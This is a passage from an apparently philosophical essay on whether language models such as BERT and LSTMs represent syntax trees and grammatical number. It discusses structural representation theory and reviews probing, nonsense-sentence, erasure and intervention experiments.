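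Williams mainly worries that a model trained only on text may be unable to represent the world beyond it. This is much less of a problem for syntax, since the structure of a sentence belongs to the text the model reads and continues. But the trees don't appear in the text, and ordinary training doesn't score them. A match with trees can therefore contribute to success only by helping the model predict words.

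This standard differs from correct grammar. Suppose that, in the training text, 10% of writers continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" and the rest with "are". The best possible prediction gives "is" a probability of 10%. A model that ruled it out would follow the grammar more strictly but do its task worse. Later training on people's ratings might favour the grammatical form, but only to the extent that raters cared about it.

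A match can also seem to contribute to success when a different match is responsible. Activations for colour terms partly mirror the similarities between colours, but Williams points out that the model may instead be relying on a match with how people use the words, which itself mirrors the colours. He proposes adjusting the two matches separately to see which affects performance more. This is possible where word use differs from the facts it describes. For instance, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

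A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Williams discusses, gives partial evidence that a match of structure can be a representation for the network. They trained probes to read the latitude and longitude of cities from the activations of two language models, then moved the activations towards or away from the values that fitted the true coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the country a city is in, and moving them closer helped slightly. Williams argues that because the models had been trained only to predict text, the researchers should have scored the models' answers on probability and not on truth. Williams also objects that they didn't test any rival match, such as one with the words that tend to occur near each city's name.

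### What a dependency tree would need

Gładziejewski's own account of structural representation has two further conditions, according to Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*. The vehicle must be able to do its work without causal contact with the target, and the system must be able to detect when the vehicle is wrong. Together with Williams's conditions, they give this list:

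| Condition | The rat's map | A dependency tree |
|---|---|---|
| Match | Connections between cells follow the nearness of places | Distances between activations follow the links between words |
| Causal sensitivity | Route planning responds to the connections | Later layers respond to the distances |
| Success relevance | A closer match gives better routes | A closer match gives better predictions of words |
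| Decoupling | The rat can plan before it sets out | The structure can guide words that the network has not yet received or produced |
| Detectable error | The rat can find a passage blocked | The network can register that its tree doesn't fit the sentence |

To test causal sensitivity, a researcher could change the activations so that "cabinet" is closer than "keys" to the gap in "The keys to the cabinet ___ on the table", without changing the information about each noun's number. The network should then shift towards "is". The same change would help in "The keys that the cabinet ___", where "cabinet" is the subject and the verb should be "holds". The change favours a singular verb in both sentences, but whether that makes the network more accurate depends on the tree, just as the effect of a connection between place cells depends on the maze.

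Decoupling is harder to apply. While a network reads a sentence, the words still control its activations. When it writes, the rest of the sentence doesn't exist yet. Goldstein and Levinstein cite research in which the model Claude 3.5 Haiku, while writing a poem, activated features for rhyming words before it wrote the lines that led to them. A model that similarly settled the structure of a clause before writing it would be more like a rat planning a route.

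Readers of "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" tend to mistake "the deer" for what the man hunted until "ran" shows that it is the subject of a new clause. In a GPT model, the activations of "hunted" and "deer" can't change in response to "ran", because they don't draw on later words. Any correction would have to appear in the activations of "ran" or later words, so a researcher who measured only the distance between "hunted" and "deer" would miss it. Some philosophers would drop the condition that a system must be able to detect its errors, which may be reasonable, since a traveller can follow a wrong map without ever finding out that it is wrong.

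### Could a detector do the same work?

Structural representation is appealing partly because it seems to set a higher bar than detection. According to Artiga (2026), sceptics accuse theories of representation of being too liberal, and many philosophers respond by looking for criteria that mere detectors can't meet.

Morgan argues that structural representations and detectors are the same thing. The account of structural representation he considers best, by the psychologist C. Randy Gallistel, requires that a vehicle match its target in structure, that causal relations maintain the match, and that the vehicle guide behaviour towards the target. The metal strip in a thermostat seems to meet all three conditions. It bends further as the room gets warmer, so the order of its shapes matches the order of temperatures, and it controls the furnace. Even a detector with only two states, such as "hot"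 and "cold", matches the order of temperatures very coarsely. Morgan allows that structural representations and detectors may be genuine representations, but says they are not distinctively mental, since even plants have them. Nirshberg and Shapiro likewise argue, as Facchin reports, that the two notions must be accepted or rejected together.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply by imagining a scrambled thermostat. In an ordinary thermostat, the strip's shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 34°C than to its shape at 17°C. In the scrambled one, the shape at 33°C is closer to the shape at 17°C. The thermostat still works as long as each shape occurs at its own temperature and triggers the right response, so the order of the shapes doesn't matter. But scrambling the connections among a rat's place cells would ruin the rat's planning.

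A defender of Morgan could restore the match by defining the closeness of two shapes as how similarly the furnace responds to them. But that relation would exist only because the furnace responds correctly to each shape individually. Unlike route planning, which responds to a connection between two cells, nothing in the thermostat responds to a relation between two shapes.

The reply suggests how a language model could handle agreement without using a tree. After the model reads "The keys to the cabinet", its latest activation might contain a value that correlates with a plural subject whose verb hasn't appeared yet. The last layers could select "are" by responding to that value, as the furnace responds to a shape. Scrambling the distances between the words at that stage then wouldn't impair agreement, even if a probe could recover the whole tree from them. On a liberal view, the value might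 represent the subject's number, but not the tree.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also claim that detectors only react, whereas structural representations let a system control its behaviour from within. For example, someone who knows a route by heart turns left on seeing the church, while a stranger with satellite navigation follows the route the device has worked out from its stored map. This distinction is less useful for syntax, because a network must respond to the words of a sentence to find its structure.

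### A smoke detector that meets the conditions

Facchin extends the objection by arguing that some detectors meet all four of Gładziejewski's conditions, and that meeting them is therefore not enough for something to work as a representation.

Facchin's main example is an imaginary smoke detector. Fires in the building also produce heavy, toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out. The detector is on the ceiling and can't sense them, so an engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the detector senses smoke and keeps the alarm ringing afterwards. A longer fire produces both more fumes and more charge, so the charge matches the amount of fumes without any contact between them. The engineer also adds a timer and a heat-sensitive strip. If no heat has reached the strip when the timer runs out, the device treats the smoke as a false alarm and stops ringing. The capacitor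 now seems to match its target in a way that guides behaviour, to be independent of that target, and to let the system catch its errors. Yet it works just like a battery, and he thinks it would be absurd to call it a representation.

Facchin defends this example by arguing that the order of a detector's states in time always matters, even if, as with the thermostat's scrambled strip, their order needn't matter in other respects. If a room goes from 17°C to 33°C and then to 34°C, the strip has to take the corresponding shapes in the same order and at the same intervals, or the furnace will respond wrongly. He applies the same argument to the capacitor and the fumes.

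This seems to be the weak step. The furnace responds to the strip's present shape and never compares it with an earlier one. The shapes come in the right order because each is right when it occurs, and the furnace would work just as well without any record of the order. Shea makes a similar point about vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for different predators. Even if the pitch of the calls happened to follow the height of the predators, a monkey would respond to each call separately and not to the difference in pitch between two calls. Facchin agrees about the pitch but says the calls must still come in the same order as the predators. That is true, but a monkey needs only the present call to know what to do.

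The reply to Facchin therefore depends on a strict reading of causal sensitivity, which requires some process to take the relation itself as its input. Anyone who uses this reply has to apply the same standard to language models. Under that standard, changing a word's activation and getting a different verb would not show that the model is sensitive to distances between activations, just as jamming a thermostat's strip does not show that the thermostat is sensitive to the order of the strip's shapes.

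Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, defend structural representation by comparing the word "representation" to the word "pump". Biologists call the heart a pump, and oceanographers use the term for parts of the ocean's carbon cycle, because both move fluids mechanically, as ordinary pumps do. Similarly, a part of a mechanism is a representation if it functions as a map does. On this approach, a simple device could qualify, and the intuition that capacitors are too simple to represent anything is little reason to deny that they can.

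Facchin relies on that feeling, because he takes Ramsey's challenge to require that scientific uses of "representation" stay close to everyday ones. If experiments showed that a language model responds to the distances between its activations, and that it predicts words better when those distances match the tree more closely, he might still refuse to call the activations a representation, but he would have no reason to deny that the model uses the structure.

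## Has the probe found syntax or something that goes with it?

Even if a network's later layers respond to the distances a probe finds, those distances may match something other than the syntax tree. In "The chef chopped the onion", a reader can guess most of the links without analysing the sentence. A chef is more likely than an onion to do the chopping, "the" usually belongs to the next noun, and the verb is next to its subject. A probe that relied on word meaning, word order and familiar word pairs could score well on new sentences because these cues predict the links there too.

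Familiar word pairs alone don't reveal most of a sentence's syntactic structure. *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence* (2021) built trees by joining the words in a sentence that best predict one another according to a language model. These trees generally contained 40 to 50% of the links that linguists draw, about as many as a chain joining each word to the next. For Chinese, the trees from multilingual BERT contained 40% of the links, compared with 45% for the chain. But a probe trained on a treebank can combine several weak cues, so experiments that remove a cue and measure the remaining score are more informative.

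### Nonsense words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) trained probes on ordinary sentences from the English Web Treebank, then removed meaning from the test sentences. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with invented words wherever they had one with the right grammatical form. The results resembled Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", which has English grammar but many invented words. The syntax trees stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on the original and altered sentences.

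Every probe did worse on the nonsense sentences. The UUAS of the probe whose matrix was trained as a parser fell by an average of 15.4 points across the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. BERT still scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline whose vectors record only each word and its position.

For the structural probe, they compared the distance correlation with that of a "majority tree". This baseline ignores the words and joins the positions most often linked in sentences of the same length. BERT's lead over it fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 scored 0.580, below the 0.584 of a simple chain. BERT's lead was small even on ordinary sentences, so positions alone account for most of its distance correlation.

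On nonsense sentences, BERT keeps a large lead in finding individual links, but only about half of its already small lead in ordering the distances between all pairs of words. The evidence that activations share the structure of the whole tree is therefore weak.

However, invented words also remove information about part of speech. "Onion" appears as a noun many times in BERT's training data, but BERT has to infer an invented word's part of speech from its ending and its neighbours. The probes were also trained on ordinary sentences, where meaning helps to predict syntax, so the drop may reflect a weakness in the probes rather than in the networks. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge this, and say they had too few invented words to train the probes on nonsense as well. They conclude that existing probes use meaning, and make no claim about how much syntax BERT represents.

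### Familiar words in nonsense sentences

In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) used only words the networks already knew. Their procedure replaces individual words, although the abstract describes it as swapping constituents, or phrases. Each replacement occurs elsewhere in the Penn Treebank with the same part of speech and the same types of link to its head and dependents. For example, "Mr. Vinken is chairman of Elsevier N.V." became "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills".

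They also trained probes on the nonsense sentences, which Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had been unable to do. Their probes looked for phrase structure, which groups words into nested phrases instead of linking them in pairs. One task was to name the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words. Another was to rebuild the whole tree, scored by F1, which combines the share of correct phrases that the probe finds with the share of its phrases that are correct. These are the results for RoBERTa, with its lead over an untrained BERT in brackets:

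| Training and test sentences | Smallest shared phrase, accuracy (%) | Whole tree, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.8 (+23.4) | 82.6 (+31.2) |
| A third of the words replaced | 79.7 (+25.6) | 77.8 (+31.7) |
| Two thirds replaced | 77.4 (+23.1) | 72.8 (+28.1) |

Replacing two thirds of the words lowered the score for whole trees by about ten points, but it lowered the lead over the untrained network by only three. So most of what training contributed to the score doesn't depend on sentences making sense. Some of the drop may come from bad grammar, since the replacements produced strings such as "ca succeed either board". But probes trained on nonsense sentences relied most on largely different units of the network than probes trained on the originals. This suggests that meaning does help on ordinary text, as Hall Maudslay and Cotterell had argued.

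Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023) improved the sentences' grammar in a follow-up, *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*. They replaced only content words and added rules for each language, so that replacing "apple" with "bicycle" also changes "an" to "a". In a small test, raters judged 78% of the English sentences grammatical, compared with 36% for an earlier method. As in the experiment with invented words, they trained the probes on ordinary sentences. The probes had to find each word's head.

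Multilingual BERT's accuracy in English fell from 74.2% to 70.4%. Across five languages, its drop ranged from 3.2 points in Russian to 7.3 in Arabic. A multilingual GPT model lost between 5.4 and 12.6 points. Most of these losses are well below the 15.4-point drop for invented words. This suggests that much of the larger drop came from the words being unfamiliar, although the models and probes also differed.

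Both sets of results are good evidence that probes can recover trees without much help from meaning. But the replacement words share the grammatical properties of the originals, and the word order hardly changes. For example, in "growth without Elsevier Hills", a preposition still comes between two nouns. A probe that combined parts of speech with how close words are to each other would also pass this test.

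### The same words in a different order

Swapping a sentence's subject and object tests whether a network's activations follow word order even when the words' meanings suggest the opposite roles. In *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*, Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) trained probes to tell subjects from objects using only the noun's own activation. They tested the probes on pairs like "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef". Both sentences contain the same words, so a probe can't get both right from the words alone.

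In BERT's early layers, the probes' classifications mostly matched the role a noun usually has. In higher layers, the probes classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy. The researchers also trained and tested probes on sentences scrambled so that no word moved more than two places. Accuracy for nouns in unexpected roles fell close to chance, so a noun's rough position in the sentence isn't enough to explain the probes' success in higher layers.

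BERT's activations therefore encode a noun's grammatical role even when the role is implausible. An ordinary structural probe doesn't distinguish these roles. But a network could produce this result without representing a tree, by following the rule that the noun before the verb in a simple English clause is the subject.

### Neighbouring words

Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, asked how much a word's activation in BERT-base reveals about the words around it. They trained probes to predict those words from the activation, out of 8,282 candidates.

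| Word to be named | Best accuracy (%) | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Next word | 62.3 | 3 |
| Previous word | 51.2 | 2 |
| Word two places away | 24.2 | 6 |
| Word three places away | 14.7 | 5 |

Accuracy was only about 6 to 12% before the network had mixed in any context. The table's figures probably understate the useful information, since naming "onions" instead of "onion" counts as an error but would often help a parser just as much.

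Kunz and Kuhlmann propose the context-only hypothesis, that a syntactic probe uses only the identities of neighbouring words. They argue that the usual baselines can't reject it. Control tasks only test memorising, and context-free vectors contain no information about neighbours. An untrained network does mix in that information, but a trained one may do better simply because it preserves it in a more useful form. Syntactic probes also do best in the middle layers, where words two or three places away are easiest to recover, which fits the hypothesis.

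Restricting the probe doesn't settle the matter either. With up to 512 training examples, probes detected links better from BERT's context-free vectors than from layer 6. If layer 6 contained the links in an easily readable form, its advantage should have been greatest when the probe had few examples to learn from. Kunz and Kuhlmann suspect that probes first learn the easiest links, such as those between "the" and its noun, and that a clear record of the word itself helps with these.

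The experiment shows only that a probe could rely on neighbouring words. That it does so is least plausible for links between distant words. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", "keys" is four places before "are", and even words three places away were recoverable less than 15% of the time. A probe that reliably found such links would need information about more than the immediate neighbours.

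### Distance and depth

Probes are less accurate on links between distant words. In 2025, Diego-Simón and colleagues tested the structural probe and the Polar Probe on layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. They used treebank sentences and 80,000 generated sentences that varied one property at a time, and checked whether the probe's spanning tree joined the subject to its verb.

| Property varied | Example | Effect |
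|---|---|---|
| Distance | The mouse quickly and silently moves | A distance of three words cuts accuracy by about 40 points |
| Depth | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | Accuracy on "fox" and "protects" falls with more nesting, though they stay adjacent |
| Nouns in between | The mouse by the cat moves | The probe often joins "moves" to both nouns |
| Predictability of the words | (sentences with one such phrase) | Small and inconsistent |

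The third example is as simple as "The keys to the cabinet are big", yet more of the trees were wrong than right. The problem was somewhat smaller with BERT, perhaps because its activations draw on the words both before and after each word. The Polar Probe also did worse when both nouns agreed with the verb than when only the subject did, so it seems to use the verb's form to identify the subject.

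Despite these biases, both probes found far more links in treebank sentences than a baseline based on word positions did. They also outperformed the raw activations, except on very deep links. The weak effect of predictability is also consistent with the small drops in performance on grammatical nonsense. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest that probes should perform better on nonsense than on long or deeply nested links.

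It is unclear whether the bias towards nearby words comes from the probes or the networks. Most links in the training sentences join adjacent words, which rewards a probe for favouring nearby pairs. The network may also encode syntax in a form that no linear probe can read, or may get the structure wrong itself. As distance increased, the Polar Probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, although both read the same activations, so at least part of the bias depends on how researchers train the matrix.

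In August 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues added a breakdown by type of link. They trained a structural probe as usual, then computed the share of links it recovered for each of 42 types. The share was highest for the auxiliaries of passive verbs and for fixed expressions such as "up to". It was lowest for links between clauses, such as the one between "burned" and "forgot" in "the cookies burned because I forgot them". Frequency doesn't explain the difference, because some high- and low-scoring types are about equally common.

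Three properties accounted for 74% of the variation between types in BERT-base:

accuracy ≈ 1.045 − 0.252 × (mean log distance) − 0.082 × (diversity of heads) + 0.163 × (spread of log distance)

Doubling the typical distance between linked words lowers the predicted accuracy by about 17 points, if the other two properties stay the same. Diversity is how varied the heads of a type of link are, measured in bits, with words of similar meaning counted as partly the same. Each additional bit of diversity lowers the predicted accuracy by about eight points. The coefficients had the same signs in all five ordinary models. In a model trained on shuffled sentences, distance had almost no effect, so the pattern doesn't come from the treebank alone.

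The effect of diversity is most relevant to abstraction. If a network marked the link between a verb and its object in the same way for every verb, a wide range of verbs shouldn't make that link harder to find. Vigneaux and colleagues take the effect as a measure of the limits of abstraction in language models, but it could also mean that the probe fails to separate an abstract marking from the meanings of individual words. We also can't tell what a probe relies on when it succeeds just from a formula that predicts where it fails.

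Some types of link also depart from the general pattern. In "I think he needs cookies", a link joins "think" to "needs". Links of this type are often long, with one in ten spanning about 17 words or more, but BERT's accuracy on them hardly changes with distance, which a preference for nearby words can't explain. Verbs like "think" signal that a clause will follow, which may help the probe, but it must still pick out the right verb among many words.

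### People use these cues too

One reply to all these studies is that people also rely on meaning and distance. *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences* (2022) compared people's judgements of agreement in ordinary and meaningless sentences. People were less accurate on the meaningless ones in every structure but one. BERT tended to do worse on the same structures as people did, and on meaningless sentences the two sets of scores shared 65% of their variance. Vigneaux and colleagues note that people, too, find sentences harder to process when linked words are further apart.

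The reply is right that sensitivity to a cue doesn't show that syntax is missing. Someone who hears "she saw the man with the telescope" may use what they know about the situation to decide who has the telescope, but they still arrive at one of two structures. Meaning and nearness can be evidence for a syntactic tree without replacing it. Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that people can still understand "The onion chopped the chef", even though it is absurd.

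But the reply only removes an argument against syntax in networks, without providing evidence for it. The resemblance to people is also limited. In their summary of research on agreement, Arps and colleagues report that BERT generally loses more accuracy than people do on meaningless sentences. They also report that *Does BERT really agree?* (2022) found that BERT gets agreement right in such sentences only when their structure is simple. And people rarely have trouble finding the subject of "The keys to the cabinet are big".

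Tests on people also measure people's own responses, whereas these probing studies measure the errors of a probe. Language models tend to be more confident about a verb's form when both preceding nouns agree with it, but the Polar Probe does worse in exactly those sentences. These results are compatible because the model predicts the verb from the words before it, while the probe is applied to the finished sentence, where the verb's form may indicate which noun is the subject. A probe's mistakes are therefore a poor guide to the network's own.

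### Sentences that would decide the question

An average UUAS gives little weight to the sentences in which syntax and the other cues disagree. Suppose a test set has 1,000 links, and the cues point to the wrong word for only 50 of them. A probe that used only the cues might find 800 of the other 950 links and none of the 50. A probe that followed the tree might find 760 of the 950 and 40 of the 50. Both would have a UUAS of 80%. Papadimitriou and colleagues found the same problem in BERT, where high average accuracy in every layer hid the early layers' failure on nouns in unexpected roles.

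A better test would use sets of sentences in which the cues conflict. These four contain the same six words:

| Sentence | Subject of "barked" | Nearest noun | Likeliest to bark | First noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dog near the chef barked | dog | chef | dog | dog |
| The chef near the dog barked | chef | dog | dog | chef |
| Near the chef the dog barked | dog | dog | dog | chef |
| Near the dog the chef barked | chef | chef | dog | dog |

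Each cue is right in two sentences out of four. Combining them doesn't help, because all three cues are the same in "The chef near the dog barked" and "Near the chef the dog barked", which have different subjects. The form of the verb doesn't help either, since "barked" goes with both nouns. The researcher would check which noun's vector is closer to the verb's and count a set as passed only if all four answers were right. Guessing would pass one set in 16.

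A probe could still pass by ignoring any noun that follows "near". The test set would also need other structures, such as "The chef that the dog chased barked", where that rule excludes neither noun. It would need longer versions, with adverbs added so that the subject isn't among the words nearest the verb, and nonsense versions made from familiar words. Chen and Chin already use one control of this kind, keeping the main verb the same while changing the type of clause that follows it.

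A probe shouldn't be trained on the same structures it is tested on. Generated sentences are very regular, which can make results misleading, as Kodner and Gupta (2020) show in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*. In an earlier experiment, networks briefly trained on sentences with one structure then predicted new sentences with that structure better than sentences with other structures. This seemed to show that the networks represented the structure. Kodner and Gupta repeated the experiment with a model that uses only sequences of up to four words, and found the same kind of effect for six of the seven sentence types. They also found it for six of the seven in networks that had adapted to scrambled sentences. The effects were smaller than in the original experiment, but the original study set no threshold for how large an effect would count as evidence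 of syntax.

Before using the test set, researchers should therefore confirm that models without syntax fail it. One of these models should be given each word and its three neighbours on either side, to test the context-only hypothesis. Kunz and Kuhlmann would still object that no baseline can reproduce everything in a network's activations except the syntax. They seem right, but if a probe passed and all these models failed, there would be few plausible explanations other than syntax.

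If a probe trained on an ordinary treebank fails, researchers could train a second probe on sentences in which the cues are right only half the time, and test it on structures absent from its training data. If the second probe passes, the structure was in the activations and the first probe missed it.

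## How can use and error be tested?

A probe only reads activations, so even passing every test with conflicting cues would not show that the network uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. They have mostly done this for properties much simpler than a syntax tree. The clearest case is grammatical number, here whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural.

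### Three criteria and three experiments

Harding proposes three criteria for when a network's activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. She regards these criteria as parts of a theory of representation, not a complete definition, and pairs each with an experiment.

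| Criterion | Experiment | Expected result for number |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Train a probe on the activations | The probe tells singular from plural subjects in new sentences |
| Use | "Ablate": make number harder to read, leaving other information alone | The network gets worse at choosing between "is" and "are" |
| Misrepresentation | "Correct": after an error, move the readable number towards the true one | The network gets better at choosing the verb |

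The test for information is ordinary probing. Use is harder to define, because the later layers don't contain a probe. A researcher can follow every multiplication in those layers without learning which of them respond to number. Harding therefore treats probes as stand-ins for the ways in which later layers might read it. An ablation a, which turns the activation h into a(h), has to make every plausible probe g less certain:

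H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

H is the uncertainty of the probe's answer. Suppose a probe gives a 95% probability that the subject of "The keys to the cabinet" is plural. H is then 0.29 bits. If the ablation lowers the probability to 60%, H rises to 0.97 bits, close to the maximum of 1.

The ablation must also preserve other information, so probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before. In Harding's example, BERT has to choose between "waves" and "wave" in "The man with the children ___ at us". Suppose a researcher makes grammatical number harder to read, and BERT then gives the two forms equal probability. This result suggests that BERT was using number, but if the ablation also scrambled the information about how the words are linked, that alone could explain the result.

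The "Correct" intervention has the same requirement about other properties, but it moves every plausible probe's answer towards the truth. Suppose a network continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and a probe gives a 20% probability that the subject is singular. The researcher adjusts the activation until the probe gives 90%. If this makes the network more likely to continue with "is", Harding counts the original activation as having misrepresented number.

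Both interventions are idealised, since nobody can check every plausible probe or every other property. Harding suggests training several probes as a sample, controlling for other properties that might explain the effect, and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size. She treats the definitions as a target that real experiments approximate to different degrees.

Harding's revision after peer review is stricter than the June 2023 preprint. In the preprint, any worsening of the output after an ablation counted as use, and any improvement after a correction counted as misrepresentation. The revision requires the output to change "in an expected way". In an example Harding credits to a referee, a model gives "is" 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". Ablating number should bring both close to 50%. If the model instead gave "was" 99% and "were" 1%, its predictions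 might be worse, but the singular verb would still be far more likely than the plural.

The revised version also specifies that plausible probes are linear and no larger than necessary, unless there is reason to think otherwise. It treats only the evidence for representation as a matter of degree, whereas the preprint treated representation itself that way.

Even the revised definition of misrepresentation seems too broad. If a probe gives the subject an even chance of being singular or plural, the activation is uninformative about number rather than wrong, yet correcting it could still change the verb from "are" to "is". Millière and Buckner describe a better procedure, in which the researcher corrects the activation only after checking that the probe reads the wrong number from it.

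### Correcting a recurrent network

An early experiment came close to a "correct" intervention on grammatical number. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence one word at a time and updates a stored state. They trained probes to predict from this state whether the sentence's main verb was singular or plural. They compared sentences in which the network gave the right verb form a higher probability with sentences in which it gave the wrong form a higher probability.

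Probes on the upper layer's memory cell were right 91% of the time for sentences the network got right, but only 65% for those it got wrong. In one set of sentences, a noun with the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. The two groups already differed at the subject, before that noun appeared. After it, the probes' accuracy on the failed sentences fell below chance. A probe that is consistently below 50% on a two-way choice picks the wrong number more often than the right one, which one would expect if the network misrepresented the number rather than lost it. Giulianelli and colleagues, however, describe the information as gone by that point.

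For the intervention, they paused the network just after the subject and compared the probes' predictions with the correct label. They changed the network's state slightly to make the predictions more accurate, then let it read on. They did this for every test sentence, even when the network was not about to make a mistake.

| Test sentences | Correct verb preferred, before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
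| Ordinary | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| Nonsense | 70.7 | 75.6 |

There were only 41 ordinary sentences, so the improvement on them is a net gain of three. The nonsense set contained nine variants of each, 369 in all, and the net gain there was 18.

One of Giulianelli and colleagues' examples is "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". Before the intervention, the network gave "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests". Afterwards "suggests" was clearly more probable, mostly because the probability of "suggest" had fallen. This is good evidence of use, since a small change guided by the probes affected the verb several words later but hardly changed the probabilities of the words in between. The evidence of misrepresentation is weaker, because Giulianelli and colleagues report overall accuracy, not whether the corrections worked in the sentences where the probes had decoded the wrong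 number.

*Under the Hood* found less information about number in sentences that its network got wrong, but *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, found that a network's state largely contained the information needed to choose a word's suffix even when the network chose the wrong one. In such cases the error presumably comes from how the network uses the state, so there may be little in the state to correct.

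### Decodable but not used

Erasing a property from a network's activations tests whether the network uses that property, and the test doesn't require the network to make errors. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT-base in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property and removed from the activations the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes, each trained on what was left, until a probe could do no better than always giving the most common answer. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

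The study didn't include grammatical number among its six properties, but its results show how much a property's decodability can differ from the model's use of it. The results here cover five of the six properties, for activations from the last layer. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, which was easy because the words were visible in its input.

| Property erased | Probe's accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words correct after erasure (%) | Words correct after random removal (%) |
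|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of dependency link | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes identified where phrases began and ended with far higher accuracy than the 59% achievable by always giving the most common answer, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across all six properties, the probe's accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage done by erasure, though six is a small number for such a comparison.

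Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer need them at the last one. The result is also less clear when BERT has to predict a hidden word, as it did in training. In that setting, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and erasing information about where they end lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random removal.

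The result for dependency links is the most relevant to syntax but the least informative. BERT-base's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly everything. Removing random directions did almost as much damage. For hidden words, the procedure removed a nominal 820 directions, more than the activations have, and accuracy was 4.7% with both kinds of removal. These figures can't show whether BERT uses the type of a link.

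### Erasing number from BERT

Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, applied the same erasure method to number. They gave BERT-base Linzen and colleagues' agreement test, using sentences from Wikipedia with the verb hidden. They erased number either from the activation of the subject noun or from the activation at the gap, one layer at a time. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points:

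| Layer | Number erased at the noun | Number erased at the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing equally many random directions caused a drop of at most one point in any of these layers. BERT therefore depends on the number encoded at the noun in its early layers and at the gap in its last ones. At layer 8, neither erasure caused a drop of more than four points. Either the activations of other words encode the number at that layer, or the noun and the gap both encode it and each can compensate when it is erased from the other.

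The researchers also blocked attention between particular words. Blocking attention from the gap to the noun reduced performance by only about 10 points, even across several layers. The drop was as large as about 40 points when no word could attend to the noun, so most of the information evidently reaches the gap through other words.

A probe alone would have missed this difference between layers, because number is almost perfectly decodable from the noun in every layer, including layers 9 to 12, where erasing it from the noun has no effect on the verb. Information about a word can therefore be decodable throughout a network but affect the output only in some layers.

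BERT also encoded number separately for nouns and verbs. Erasing the directions learned from verbs did no harm at the noun, and erasing those learned from nouns had little effect at the gap. A probe trained on both kinds of word can detect number in either, which might wrongly suggest that BERT has one general marker for "plural". The lack of harm also serves as a control, suggesting that the method doesn't simply damage whatever activation it alters.

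All these results come from an LSTM and from BERT, which are old and small by current standards. Newer work has moved from erasing a property to tracing circuits, the parts of a network that jointly produce a behaviour. Millière and Buckner cite a 2024 study by Marks and colleagues that identified circuits for subject–verb agreement, and a 2025 study that did the same for sentences, such as questions, in which a phrase appears away from the position where it is interpreted. Tracing a circuit can show which components pass grammatical number from the subject to the verb. Lasri and colleagues left this question open because they blocked attention for whole layers at once.

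### What makes a state wrong?

If erasing information about grammatical number from a network's internal state makes the network choose the wrong verb form, that shows the state affects the output. Millière and Buckner point out that this doesn't make the state correct or incorrect about anything. A researcher who "corrects" an activation moves it towards a label she has chosen. To say the activation was wrong before, she also needs a theory of what the state is for.

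Grammar and prediction can set different standards for what counts as an error. Suppose a test text contains the mistake "The key to the cabinets are missing", and a network that has read as far as "cabinets" predicts "are". Moving the network's state towards singular makes "is" more likely, which improves its grammar but not its prediction of the text. The probabilities change in the same way whichever standard we apply, so the intervention can't show whether predicting "are" was an error.

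Harding handles this by stipulating the task and the measure of success. Her verdicts are therefore relative to a task. She chose this deliberately to avoid deciding whether language models have meanings of their own, independent of human interpretation. This may be enough for someone trying to find the cause of a model's mistakes. But the claim that a network misrepresents grammatical number then depends partly on what the researcher wants the network to do.

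Millière and Buckner, like Williams, look to training for a standard of error that doesn't depend on the researcher. Predicting words correctly often requires tracking their grammatical roles, so training favours internal states that do this. It is then plausible that some states have the function of tracking grammatical number, and that they are in error when they track it incorrectly.

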